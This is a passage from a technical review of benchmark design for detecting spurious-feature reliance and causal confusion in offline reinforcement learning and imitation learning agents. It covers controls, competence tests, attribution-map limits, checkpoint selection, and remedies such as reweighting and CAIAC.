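Their offline experiment on hidden confounders has a similar imbalance. A policy that sees a noisy measurement of the hidden variable earns an average reward of 0.712, compared with 0.432 for a policy that doesn't. This difference mainly shows that the measurement is useful, which the design guaranteed. A comparison of learning methods should give every method the same inputs and include any agent with privileged information as a reference.

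### Tests of competence and of every combination

A failing agent may be unable to do the task at all, so researchers usually also test it where the features agree. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck in levels like those used in training, separately from how often they ran past a misplaced coin. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents with memory, likewise reports accuracy on the original tasks separately from the rate of spurious reasoning.

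An agent can succeed in matched situations without having the skills it needs in mismatched ones. Maze had this problem because most of its recorded routes led to one corner. In the door task, the left and right doors are each correct in half of the matched episodes and half of the mismatched ones, so the agent practises every route it will need.

The tests should cover all four combinations of arrow and floor, with a separate result for each. An agent that always succeeds in three combinations and always fails in the fourth averages 75%, the same as an agent that succeeds 75% of the time in each. Gupta and colleagues' average for Traffic-World could hide a failure like this.

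Reporting the worst combination beside the average solves this, but the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. If an agent's true success rate is 50% in all four combinations and each gets 400 test episodes, the lowest of the four results will average about 47%. With 40 episodes each, it will average about 42%. The control agent's worst result has the same bias, so it's a better point of comparison than the true rate.

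When a feature has more than two values, a map of the results can be more useful than their minimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different place in each. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the agents reached the cheese in more of the maze. They often failed in only part of the maze, which a single success rate would not have shown. The maps show one trained agent per setting, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how much agents vary.

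A benchmark should also record which wrong action the agent took. An agent that has learned to open the middle door whenever the arrow and floor disagree never succeeds in mismatched episodes. An agent that follows the floor never succeeds in them either, but it opens the door that the floor colour indicates. The middle door is included to distinguish these two failures. Xing and colleagues' shortcut score makes the same distinction for robots.

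### The amount of evidence in the record

A single ambiguous dataset shows only whether a learner fails at one level of ambiguity. A failure could mean that the learner does not use the evidence in the dataset or that the dataset contains too little of it. Varying the share of mismatched episodes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their training levels, shows how much evidence the learner needs.

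The number of mismatched episodes tested should include zero. At zero, the score measures only the learner's existing preference, which gives a baseline for judging how far the first few mismatched episodes change the agent's behaviour.

The total number of episodes should stay fixed while the share of mismatched episodes changes. Otherwise an improvement could come from having more training data, as it could in Gupta and colleagues' subsets of the Enduro data. One additional dataset can separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of mismatches. A dataset of 1,000 episodes with 50 mismatches has the same number of mismatches as one of 5,000 episodes at 1%, and the same share as one of 5,000 at 5%. The smaller dataset needs its own control because it gives the agent less training data overall.

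### How easy each feature is to see

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn an unintended goal when it is simpler to recognise than the intended one, or when it provides more frequent reward. A coloured floor, for example, is easier to see than an arrow because it fills much of the image, while the arrow may take up a few pixels. If the spurious feature is always the easier one to see, researchers cannot tell from the benchmark whether agents follow it for that reason.

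To compare how easily agents learn each feature, the designer can train one agent on a version where only the arrow predicts the reward and another on a version where only the floor colour does. The feature that takes fewer gradient steps to reach, say, 90% success is probably easier to learn. The designer can then enlarge the arrow and shrink the floor colour to a small patch. If agents follow the floor colour both before and after this change, its size doesn't explain their choice. If they follow whichever feature is larger, the benchmark mostly measures visibility.

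Few studies have made this swap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came close when they changed the number of grids showing the dish. Maze experiments have found conflicting preferences for colour and shape, which is another reason to test more than one drawing of the same features.

### Actions and rewards in the record

Unlike behavioural cloning, offline reinforcement learning requires data that includes failed choices. If the recorded agent always opened the right door, the dataset has no examples of wrong doors going unrewarded. The values of wrong doors then depend on extrapolation and on CQL's penalty. An agent might open the wrong door in a mismatched test because the data contained no evidence against it.

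A behaviour policy that makes some mistakes fills this gap. In the invented record, it opens the arrow's door in 80% of episodes and each of the other two in 10%, regardless of the floor colour. These mistakes don't affect the ambiguity, because the arrow and floor are fixed before the agent moves. In a task like Suau's Key2Door, a policy that made more mistakes would produce more examples that resolve the ambiguity, so the designer could not vary the mistake rate and the ambiguity independently.

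Coverage matters most when mismatched episodes are rare. If a dataset contains five of them, there is a 59% chance that the agent never opens the floor's door in any of the five. The dataset then has evidence that the arrow's door gives a reward in these situations, but no evidence that the floor's door doesn't. A designer can prevent this by fixing in advance how many of these episodes contain each action.

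Gupta and colleagues recorded one trained agent in each of Traffic-World and Maze, so their results don't show how much the agents' confusion depended on the mistakes in the data. Comparing records from a careful and a careless behaviour policy, with the same share of mismatches in each, would show this.

### Measuring reliance on the spurious feature

The most common measure is the gap in return between two agents in the same distinguishing tests:

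$$G=J(\pi_{\text{control}})-J(\pi_{\text{ambiguous}})$$

Here $J$ is the average return, $\pi_{\text{control}}$ is the policy trained on the control dataset, and $\pi_{\text{ambiguous}}$ is the policy trained on the ambiguous one. If $\pi_{\text{control}}$ opens the right door in 94% of mismatched episodes and $\pi_{\text{ambiguous}}$ does so in 31%, the gap is 63 percentage points.

The gap shows how much the ambiguity reduces performance. It can be small even when an agent relies heavily on the wrong feature, because doing so may barely affect performance. In the tool-use study, for example, agents made many unnecessary searches but still answered correctly. The gap is also a reliable measure only if the control is sound.

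It differs from the gap in the CartPole demonstration, which compares one policy's return before and after the change. A poor policy can do well on that measure. CausalPPO's return did not drop with the heavy pole, but CausalPPO scored 346 under training conditions, compared with 490 for StandardPPO. A policy that let the pole fall at once in both conditions would also show no drop.

Another measure alters only the spurious feature and records how the agent's action changes. Let $z$ be the spurious feature, $z'$ its altered value, and $c$ everything else in the observation. The average change is

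$$D=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid c,z)-\pi(a\mid c,z')\big|\Big].$$

$D$ is 0 if the feature makes no difference and 1 if altering it always changes the action completely. Suppose a policy opens the left door with probability 0.9 on a blue floor and 0.3 on a grey one, and otherwise opens the right door. Changing the floor colour changes each door's probability by 0.6, so $D$ is 0.6. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, $D$ is the share of situations in which altering the feature changes its choice.

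The table gives the results that five simple policies would produce in the door task. The first three columns of results are percentages of test episodes, and the last two are values of $D$.

| Policy | Right door, matched | Right door, mismatched | Floor's door, mismatched | Change when the floor alters | Change when the arrow alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
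| Follows the floor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens the middle door if they disagree | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes left | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens a door at random | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always goes left doesn't rely on the floor by this measure, but it hasn't learned to use the arrow either. The measure is therefore informative only if the designer also alters the causal feature.

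The designer must be able to change one feature without changing others. This is easy with a floor but often impossible with a location, since moving the goal in a maze also changes the route. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) discuss such "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant parts of a situation. They also warn that editing pixels directly can produce images that the game could never show, for which the network's output may be meaningless. They instead changed the game's state and let the program draw the image as usual.

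The consequences of a changed action are also hard to judge from the change alone. A different choice at a junction can ruin an episode, while many small differences along a corridor may have no effect. Reporting $D$ together with the gap in return covers both cases.

### Why attribution maps are weaker evidence

An attribution or saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network's output. Atrey and colleagues found that such maps can stay nearly the same while behaviour changes considerably, so a highlighted floor is not enough to conclude that the agent follows the floor.

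Atrey and colleagues studied saliency maps for agents trained by interaction on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. They then altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with a random number every few steps. The alterations reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, but the highlighting of the score closely followed its original pattern. Correlations between the changes in reward and in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant.

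A review covered 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents. The papers made 46 claims about the agents' behaviour based on these maps, and only three had additional or more direct experimental support.

A test for spurious features should flag networks that respond to a feature and clear networks that don't. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that tests based on some popular attribution methods cannot guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its output on a baseline input, and which treat features separately when the network does. The widely used methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

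Such a method can go wrong, for example, with a hypothetical policy that opens the left door only if the arrow points left and the floor is blue. The table gives the policy's margin of preference for the left door, and the policy opens that door when the margin is positive.

| | Blue floor | Grey floor |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow left | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Arrow right | −1.5 | −0.5 |

SHAP builds on Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the different orders in which the features could change from a baseline to the situation under study. In this example, the situation has the left arrow and a blue floor, and the baseline has the right arrow and a grey floor. Changing the floor to blue raises the margin by 1 if the arrow already points left and lowers it by 1 if the arrow points right, so the floor's average effect is zero. The arrow's effects are 2 and 0, so it receives the full credit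 of 1. The floor gets no credit, even though turning it grey would lower the margin from 0.5 to −0.5 and the agent would no longer open the left door.

The theorem concerns the worst case among networks flexible enough to represent many different functions, so it does not mean that every attribution map is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also found unreliable results in experiments on eight standard datasets. They propose querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs instead, which is essentially what $D$ does. An attribution map can still help a designer decide which features to alter.

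### Choosing settings, checkpoints and tasks

Gupta and colleagues used the distinguishing tests to pick the best checkpoint. A benchmark designer should not choose among trained agents this way, because a developer would not have those tests.

Reporting the best checkpoint's test result can overstate an agent's performance through random variation alone. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% at each of 20 checkpoints, and each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of 400 episodes. The highest of the 20 measured rates will average nearly 55%. Deterministic tests remove this error, but the selected checkpoint may still come from a brief period of good performance during training.

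The same rule applies to hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. For Traffic-World, Gupta and colleagues chose the settings with the highest benchmark score under uniform sampling. For Maze and Enduro, they instead looked for settings that reproduced published scores, which is closer to what a developer could do. They also tried several values for the rescoring interval, a setting that only active sampling has, so the two methods did not receive exactly equal tuning.

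A cleaner procedure is to fix the settings and the number of training steps on the control dataset, using only matched test episodes, and then train on the ambiguous data with the same settings for the same number of steps. The designer can plot results from mismatched episodes over all of training to show any delays, but should not use them to choose the agent. If a study also reports the best checkpoint, it should label that score as an upper bound.

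Screening tasks for an effect, as Gupta and colleagues did with 20 Atari games, can also select tasks where the effect appeared by chance. If the cue has no effect in any of 20 tasks, a test with a 5% false-positive rate still has a 64% chance of showing an effect in at least one. The designer should therefore report the results for every task, as Park and colleagues did, and retrain on the selected tasks with new seeds before measuring the effect.

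### An invented specification

The following design for the door task combines these choices. All its numbers are invented. The record contains 5,000 episodes from the behaviour policy, half with the arrow pointing each way. The designer then makes seven versions of it by redrawing only the floor. The last column shows how often an agent that follows the floor would open the correct door in new episodes with the same mixture.

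| Version | Mismatched episodes | Purpose | Success of an agent that follows the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Preference without evidence | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5 | Sweep | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50 | Sweep | 99% |
| 5% | 250 | Sweep | 95% |
| 25% | 1,250 | Sweep | 75% |
| Random floor | About 2,500 | Control | 50% |
| Plain floor | None | Proof that the arrow is enough | Not applicable |

Each agent faces 400 test episodes for each combination of arrow and floor. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error for one combination is

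$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}=0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. With ten trials, the number per condition in Xing and colleagues' tests on a real arm, it would be about 16 points.

Suppose that at the 1% share, agents open the correct door in 97% of matched episodes but only 40% of mismatched ones, while the random-floor agents reach 95% in both. If the first group chooses the door indicated by the floor in 57% of mismatched episodes and the middle door in 3%, the best explanation is that they rely on the floor. If their wrong choices are split evenly between those two doors, the mismatch has disrupted them in some other way. If the plain-floor agents also reach only 40%, the arrow is probably too hard to see and the designer should redraw it.

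The standard error of 2.5 points describes one trained agent and doesn't include variation between training runs. A different random seed gives the network different initial weights and a different order of examples, so one agent might learn to follow the arrow and another might learn to follow the floor. Testing the first agent for longer would only make the estimate for that agent more precise.

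If success rates vary between agents with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each test adds an error of $s$, the standard error of the average over $n$ agents is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{n}}.$$

If agents' true scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30 points and each agent's measured score has a standard error $s$ of 2.5 points, the mean score of 20 agents has a standard error of 6.73 points. Testing each agent on ten times as many episodes would reduce this only to 6.71, whereas doubling the number of agents would reduce it to 4.76.

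An evaluation with only a few agents can also miss an occasional failure. If one training run in five produces an agent that follows the floor, there is a 21% chance that none of seven runs, the number in Traffic-World, will produce one. With 20 runs, the chance is about 1%.

Each run should also have its own draw of which episodes get a mismatched floor. At the 0.1% share, the outcome may depend on which five episodes the designer changed, and repeated training on one dataset would not reveal this. Every method should use the same 20 draws, so that no method gains an advantage from a lucky draw. The seven versions then require 140 trained agents per method, or 280 if the designer repeats everything with a large arrow and a small patch of floor colour.

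## How far results carry over to other settings

Suppose a well-designed benchmark shows that CQL agents follow the floor colour instead of the arrow. A developer who trains robots on recorded demonstrations may want to know whether to expect the same failure and whether the same remedy would work. Both depend on why the agents failed, and researchers disagree about that.

### Wrong causes or unfamiliar situations

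De Haan and colleagues argue that the cloned policy treats the wrong variables as causes of the expert's action, and will fail when conditions change unless it finds the right ones. As evidence, they show that extra information made policies worse and that masking the misleading variable restored much of the lost reward.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, blame covariate shift, a change in how often the policy encounters each situation but not in the right action for it. In their example, a car has learned to repeat its previous action, so when it brakes by mistake, it brakes again and soon reaches situations that the human driver never demonstrated.

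Spencer and colleagues also object to the causal vocabulary. De Haan and colleagues' graph treats the previous state and action as a confounder, but the learner can see both. If the learner sees every variable and has unlimited data covering every situation, ordinary behavioral cloning recovers the expert's policy without a causal model. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failures come from limited data or from a network that cannot represent the expert's policy.

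Their analysis depends on a number $C$, the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. If the cloned policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states, its mistakes over $H$ steps grow at most in proportion to $HC\epsilon$. The same ratio applies when a designer changes the test conditions. In the partially ambiguous traffic-light record, each mismatched combination makes up 1% of the data but 25% of a balanced test, so $C$ is 25. A policy that follows the tile errs in 2% of the record and 50% of the test cases, a rate 25 times as high. Under perfect ambiguity, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

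If the network can reproduce the expert exactly, Spencer and colleagues recommend collecting more data. If it cannot, but $C$ is finite, they propose running the learner in a simulator to find out which states it reaches, then giving more weight to recorded examples of those states. With accurate weights, the mistakes grow only as $H\epsilon$, and the expert doesn't have to give more demonstrations. If the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, then in general only new answers from the expert will help.

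This argument applies better to the previous-action cue than to Maze. A policy that makes no errors from the expert's starting conditions never leaves the expert's states. In Maze, however, moving the goal changes the environment itself, so a policy that makes no errors on the recorded data can still go to the wrong corner.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues report that cloning from 25 expert trajectories came close to the expert on most standard control tasks. In Hopper, for example, cloning scored 3,258 and the expert scored 3,554. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done poorly, including de Haan and colleagues', and say they got "reasonable results" with stronger optimisation and different networks. The published scores are for the standard tasks, apparently without the previous action as an extra input. They show that cloning can learn these tasks, but are weaker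 evidence that it can ignore that cue.

### When reweighting cannot help

Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) develop this case in an appendix to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. They argue that reweighting changes how much each situation counts in the training loss, but not the recorded relation between observations and actions.

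Their example is a robot that chooses between two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, while the sheltered one succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good and the expert simply takes the one it is facing. The imitator cannot see the wind or the robot's orientation. It has a compass that shows the orientation correctly in calm weather and reversed in wind, so following the compass is the best way to predict the expert's choice. At deployment, the wind blows three-quarters of the time:

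| Policy | Success in the demonstration weather | Success at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Follows the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Always takes the sheltered route | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The task has only one step, so errors cannot accumulate, and the demonstrations include every combination of compass reading and goal position. Following the compass gives the lowest prediction error for each combination, and therefore for any weighting of them, so no reweighting can lead to a better policy.

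The proof does not carry over to data in which the cue is visible and some examples resolve the ambiguity. In the partially ambiguous traffic-light record, the policy that follows the tile is wrong in all 20 mismatched examples, so giving these examples more weight does penalize that policy. The proof also assumes a policy flexible enough to choose the best action for each observation separately. A small or undertrained network has to trade off performance on some observations against others, and the weights affect that tradeoff. The two papers therefore disagree less than their wording suggests, because their main arguments concern different kinds of data.

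Tagor and colleagues also show that removing a misleading variable does not prevent an imitator from drifting off the expert's path. They trained imitators to steer a simulated four-legged robot through mazes. The robot's compass became unreliable when the wind changed at deployment. Plain cloning with the compass never reached the goal. Without the compass, it succeeded in 77.9% of trials in a medium maze (87.6% for the expert) but only 39.8% in a large one (55.9% for the expert). In the large maze, the robot could follow the expert's path at first, then drift away and fail to recover.

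Interaction alone did not solve the problem either. Three methods that practise in the environment also had a success rate of zero in these mazes when they used the compass, because they practised in the same weather as the demonstrations. Without the compass, one of them, IQ-Learn, succeeded in 58.9% of trials in the large maze. The designers supplied the causal diagram that excludes the compass, so this result does not show that an algorithm can identify the misleading variable on its own.

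### An experiment to separate the explanations

Asking an expert for the right action in every state that the learner reaches is a common remedy for covariate shift. It does not separate the explanations, because the new examples can cover unfamiliar positions and break the link between cue and action at the same time. A more informative experiment would make these changes separately, in a simulated robot task with the previous action as the cue. The table gives the improvement that each explanation predicts:

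| Change to the training data | If the policy drifts into unfamiliar states | If it relies on the visible cue | If a hidden variable misleads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert actions in new positions, with the cue still matching | Large | Small | Small |
| Familiar positions, with the cue redrawn so that it no longer matches | Small | Large | Small |
| The missing variable added to the observation | Small | Small | Large |

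The first two datasets should contain the same number of added examples. If both changes help, drift and the cue probably both contribute to the failure. A quicker check is to place the policy in the expert's recorded states and alter only the cue. If the policy's action changes, drift cannot explain the change, because the policy has not yet moved.

The cause of a failure affects where else to expect it. Drift does more harm in longer tasks. Without the misleading sensor, Tagor and colleagues' cloned policy achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate when successful episodes lasted about 300 steps, and 71.2% when they lasted about 700. It achieved 30.8% in a humanoid robot maze where successful episodes lasted over 1,000 steps, although that robot is also harder to control. In the door task, by contrast, a policy that relied on the floor colour could ruin an episode with a single decision.

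### What general offline benchmarks measure

Most offline reinforcement learning benchmarks were not designed to identify misleading features. *D4RL* (Fu, 2020) introduces a widely used collection of the same name, with more than 40 simulated tasks in seven domains, including mazes, robot manipulation and driving. Earlier benchmarks mostly used data from a random policy or a single trained one, which real datasets seldom resemble. Gupta and colleagues' Traffic-World and Maze datasets have the same limitation.

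D4RL includes narrow datasets, recordings of poor behaviour, and demonstrations by people who may have used information that the agent lacks. Other datasets contain only pieces of the required behaviour, such as paths from A to B and from B to C when the agent has to work out how to get from A to C.

Some of these properties can make a dataset causally ambiguous. In an example from Fu, doctors treat only the sickest patients, so an algorithm could wrongly attribute their deaths to the medicine, much as in Kaddour and colleagues' drug example. But a D4RL score measures task performance without a matching control dataset or tests that separate two known features, so a high score does not show which features the agent uses.

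*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), trains agents on datasets from some Procgen game levels or some instructions for WebShop, a simulated shopping website, then tests them on new levels or instructions. The datasets vary in size and in the skill of the recorded agent. Offline methods did worse in the new environments than agents that learned by interaction, and the usual offline reinforcement learning algorithms did not outperform behavioural cloning.

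### New levels do not isolate a misleading feature

An agent can follow the wrong feature and still do well on new levels if that feature is equally reliable there. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains on 200 levels of several Procgen games, including CoinRun, and tests on unseen levels. In the original CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin and runs right can pass any number of new levels, because the coin is always at the end of the level.

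A drop in success on new levels is equally hard to interpret. Suppose an agent in the door task succeeds in 90% of training episodes but 55% of episodes in new rooms, where the arrow and floor disagree half the time. It may succeed in 90% of the new episodes where they agree and 20% of those where they disagree, which suggests that it follows the floor. Or it may succeed in 55% of both, in which case the new rooms themselves are probably the problem.

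*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) shows that such drops can occur without a misleading cue. The task is to move the hand of a two-jointed arm to the centre of a circle. The shoulder can be anywhere on the circle, but rotating the whole scene does not change the correct joint movements.

Weltevrede and colleagues first trained a network to reproduce Q-values that were deliberately too low, using four shoulder positions 90 degrees apart. When the largest underestimate was 1, the network earned the full return of 1.0 in these positions, whether or not the errors were the same in each. In new positions, it earned 0.99 if the training errors were the same in all four positions but only 0.68 if they differed. Raising the largest underestimate to 10 did no further harm as long as the errors were still the same in every position. For very wide networks, they prove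 that even extreme pessimism need not prevent generalisation if it is consistent with the task's symmetry and the Q-values of the best actions stay far enough above the others.

In offline reinforcement learning, the errors depend on which actions the dataset contains in each situation. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL, another offline algorithm, on data from one shoulder position, with these results in new positions:

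| Training method | Expert data | Suboptimal data |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Rotated copies added | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Penalty for responding differently to a rotated scene | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The shoulder position never changes in the original data, so it cannot serve as a cue for the right action, but the agent still generalises poorly.

Uneven pessimism could also make the learner rely on a spurious feature. If the recorded agent in the door task tried the middle door only on blue floors, CQL's penalty would push down that door's value mainly on grey floors. The learned values would then depend on the floor colour even though the rewards do not. A penalty for responding differently to blue and grey floors might prevent this, but the designer would have to know that the colour is irrelevant.

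Passing a test for spurious features does not guarantee success on new levels either. An agent may follow the arrow perfectly and still fail to reach the door in an unfamiliar room. Similarly, the policies without a compass in Tagor and colleagues' mazes no longer used the misleading sensor but still got lost.

### Whether a remedy works on another cue

A remedy for one cue will work on another only if both cues have the properties the remedy depends on. For example, dropout helped when the previous action had its own input, but usually did harm when that action could be inferred from joint positions. The evidence for active sampling is broader, because Gupta and colleagues tested it on a tile, a goal location and a printed action. But all three datasets contained disambiguating examples, so the results do not extend to perfectly ambiguous datasets.

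*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), by Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, proposes a method called CAIAC that makes new training examples by recombining recorded ones. Its assumptions are explicit enough to compare with a new cue before training an agent:

1. The designer divides the state into separate entities, such as a robot, a microwave and a cabinet.
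2. A model learns to predict each entity's next state. The method uses it to estimate how much the robot's action $A$ affects the next state $S'_j$ of entity $j$ when the current state is $s$, measured by the mutual information $I(S'_j;A\mid S=s)$.
3. If this value is below a threshold, the method treats the entity as outside the robot's control at that moment.
4. It replaces the entity's states before and after the action with those from another recorded step in which the robot did not control it. The robot's action stays the same.
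5. The learner trains on both the original and the altered examples.

CAIAC assumes that objects rarely affect one another and that the state includes every relevant variable. In one experiment, a robot learned skills by imitating recordings, without using rewards. In the recordings, a simulated cabinet was always open when the robot opened a microwave and always closed when it moved a kettle. When tested with the cabinet closed, the robot could still open the microwave after training with CAIAC, but failed without it.

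A broader test used D4RL's kitchen recordings and put objects in unfamiliar states. The table gives average success rates:

| Task | Without new examples | With CAIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 7% | 81% |
| Microwave | 1% | 75% |
| Burner | 1% | 13% |
| Sliding cabinet | 7% | 14% |
| Light switch | 0% | 1% |
| Hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% |

Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the recordings lack the movements needed to do some of these tasks from the robot's starting position. CAIAC can change the state of the cabinet in a recording, but it cannot add a missing arm movement. Its success with the kettle is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with the light switch, even in the same kitchen.

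CAIAC was also tested with offline reinforcement learning. In a task with four cubes, the cubes always formed a line during training but had random positions in the test. CAIAC achieved a high success rate, while the alternatives did poorly. In another task, with two cubes and no deliberate correlation, CAIAC made little difference when all 20,000 trajectories were used but helped when only a fifth of them were. An improvement from CAIAC can therefore come from better coverage of a small dataset as well as from reduced causal confusion.

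Comparing the assumptions with other cues suggests where the method would fail:

| Feature | What determines it | Likely effect of CAIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Unused cabinet | Neither the robot nor another object | Breaks the correlation |
| Previous action on screen | The agent's action | Leaves the cue in place, because the agent controls it |
| Tile in Traffic-World | The vehicle in front | Creates impossible combinations of tile and vehicle, which may or may not help |
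| Hidden wind | A variable missing from the state | Cannot alter the wind |

CAIAC could even damage a causal feature. A car does not control a traffic light, so the method might replace the red light in a recorded stop with a green one. A learner that copies actions would then learn to stop at green. A learner that uses rewards could avoid this only if the designer recalculated the reward for the altered situation. The problem does not arise with the unused cabinet, because its position does not affect how the robot should open the microwave.

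Removing a known cue can also leave an unknown one in place. In Traffic-World, an agent trained without the tile could still follow the vehicle in front and ignore the light. To test whether a remedy deals with unknown cues, one group could develop it on published datasets while another prepares datasets with secret cues. The developers would have to fix all their settings before seeing results on the secret datasets. The secret cues should be of different kinds, since a remedy that works on three coloured tiles may fail when the cue is a location or a previous action.

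### Reading the scores of pretrained models

A pretrained model adds another difficulty because it may rely on one feature rather than another for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's dataset. Suppose such a model trains on the door task with no mismatched episodes, then opens the door the arrow points to in 90% of mismatched tests. It may have learned from its pretraining images and text that arrows indicate directions.

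The model's earlier knowledge of arrows is useful wherever arrows have their usual meaning. To test whether the result applies more widely, a designer could replace the arrows with a circle for the left door and a square for the right. If success in mismatched tests falls to 50%, the original score is weak evidence of how the model would perform on tasks whose causal feature has no familiar meaning. Another version could reward the door opposite the arrow. The model's earlier knowledge would then conflict with the training data, which might make the model more likely to rely on the floor colour.

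The number of mismatched episodes a pretrained model needs is also hard to interpret. Suppose it learns to follow the arrow from five such episodes, while the same network with random initial weights needs 250. The pretrained model may be better at using rare evidence, or it may have been biased toward the arrow from the start. Repeating the test with floor colour determining the reward would help distinguish these explanations. If the pretrained model again needs only a few mismatched episodes, it probably uses evidence efficiently. If it now needs 1,000, its initial bias probably explains much of the original result.

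Pretraining data may also contain the combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. For example, a fine-tuning dataset can show each object from only one camera angle when pretraining included similar objects from many angles. The model's full training history is then less ambiguous than the fine-tuning data, which is perfectly ambiguous on its own. A benchmark should therefore describe the pretraining data as far as possible and also test the same architecture trained from random initial weights, if that version can learn the ordinary task.
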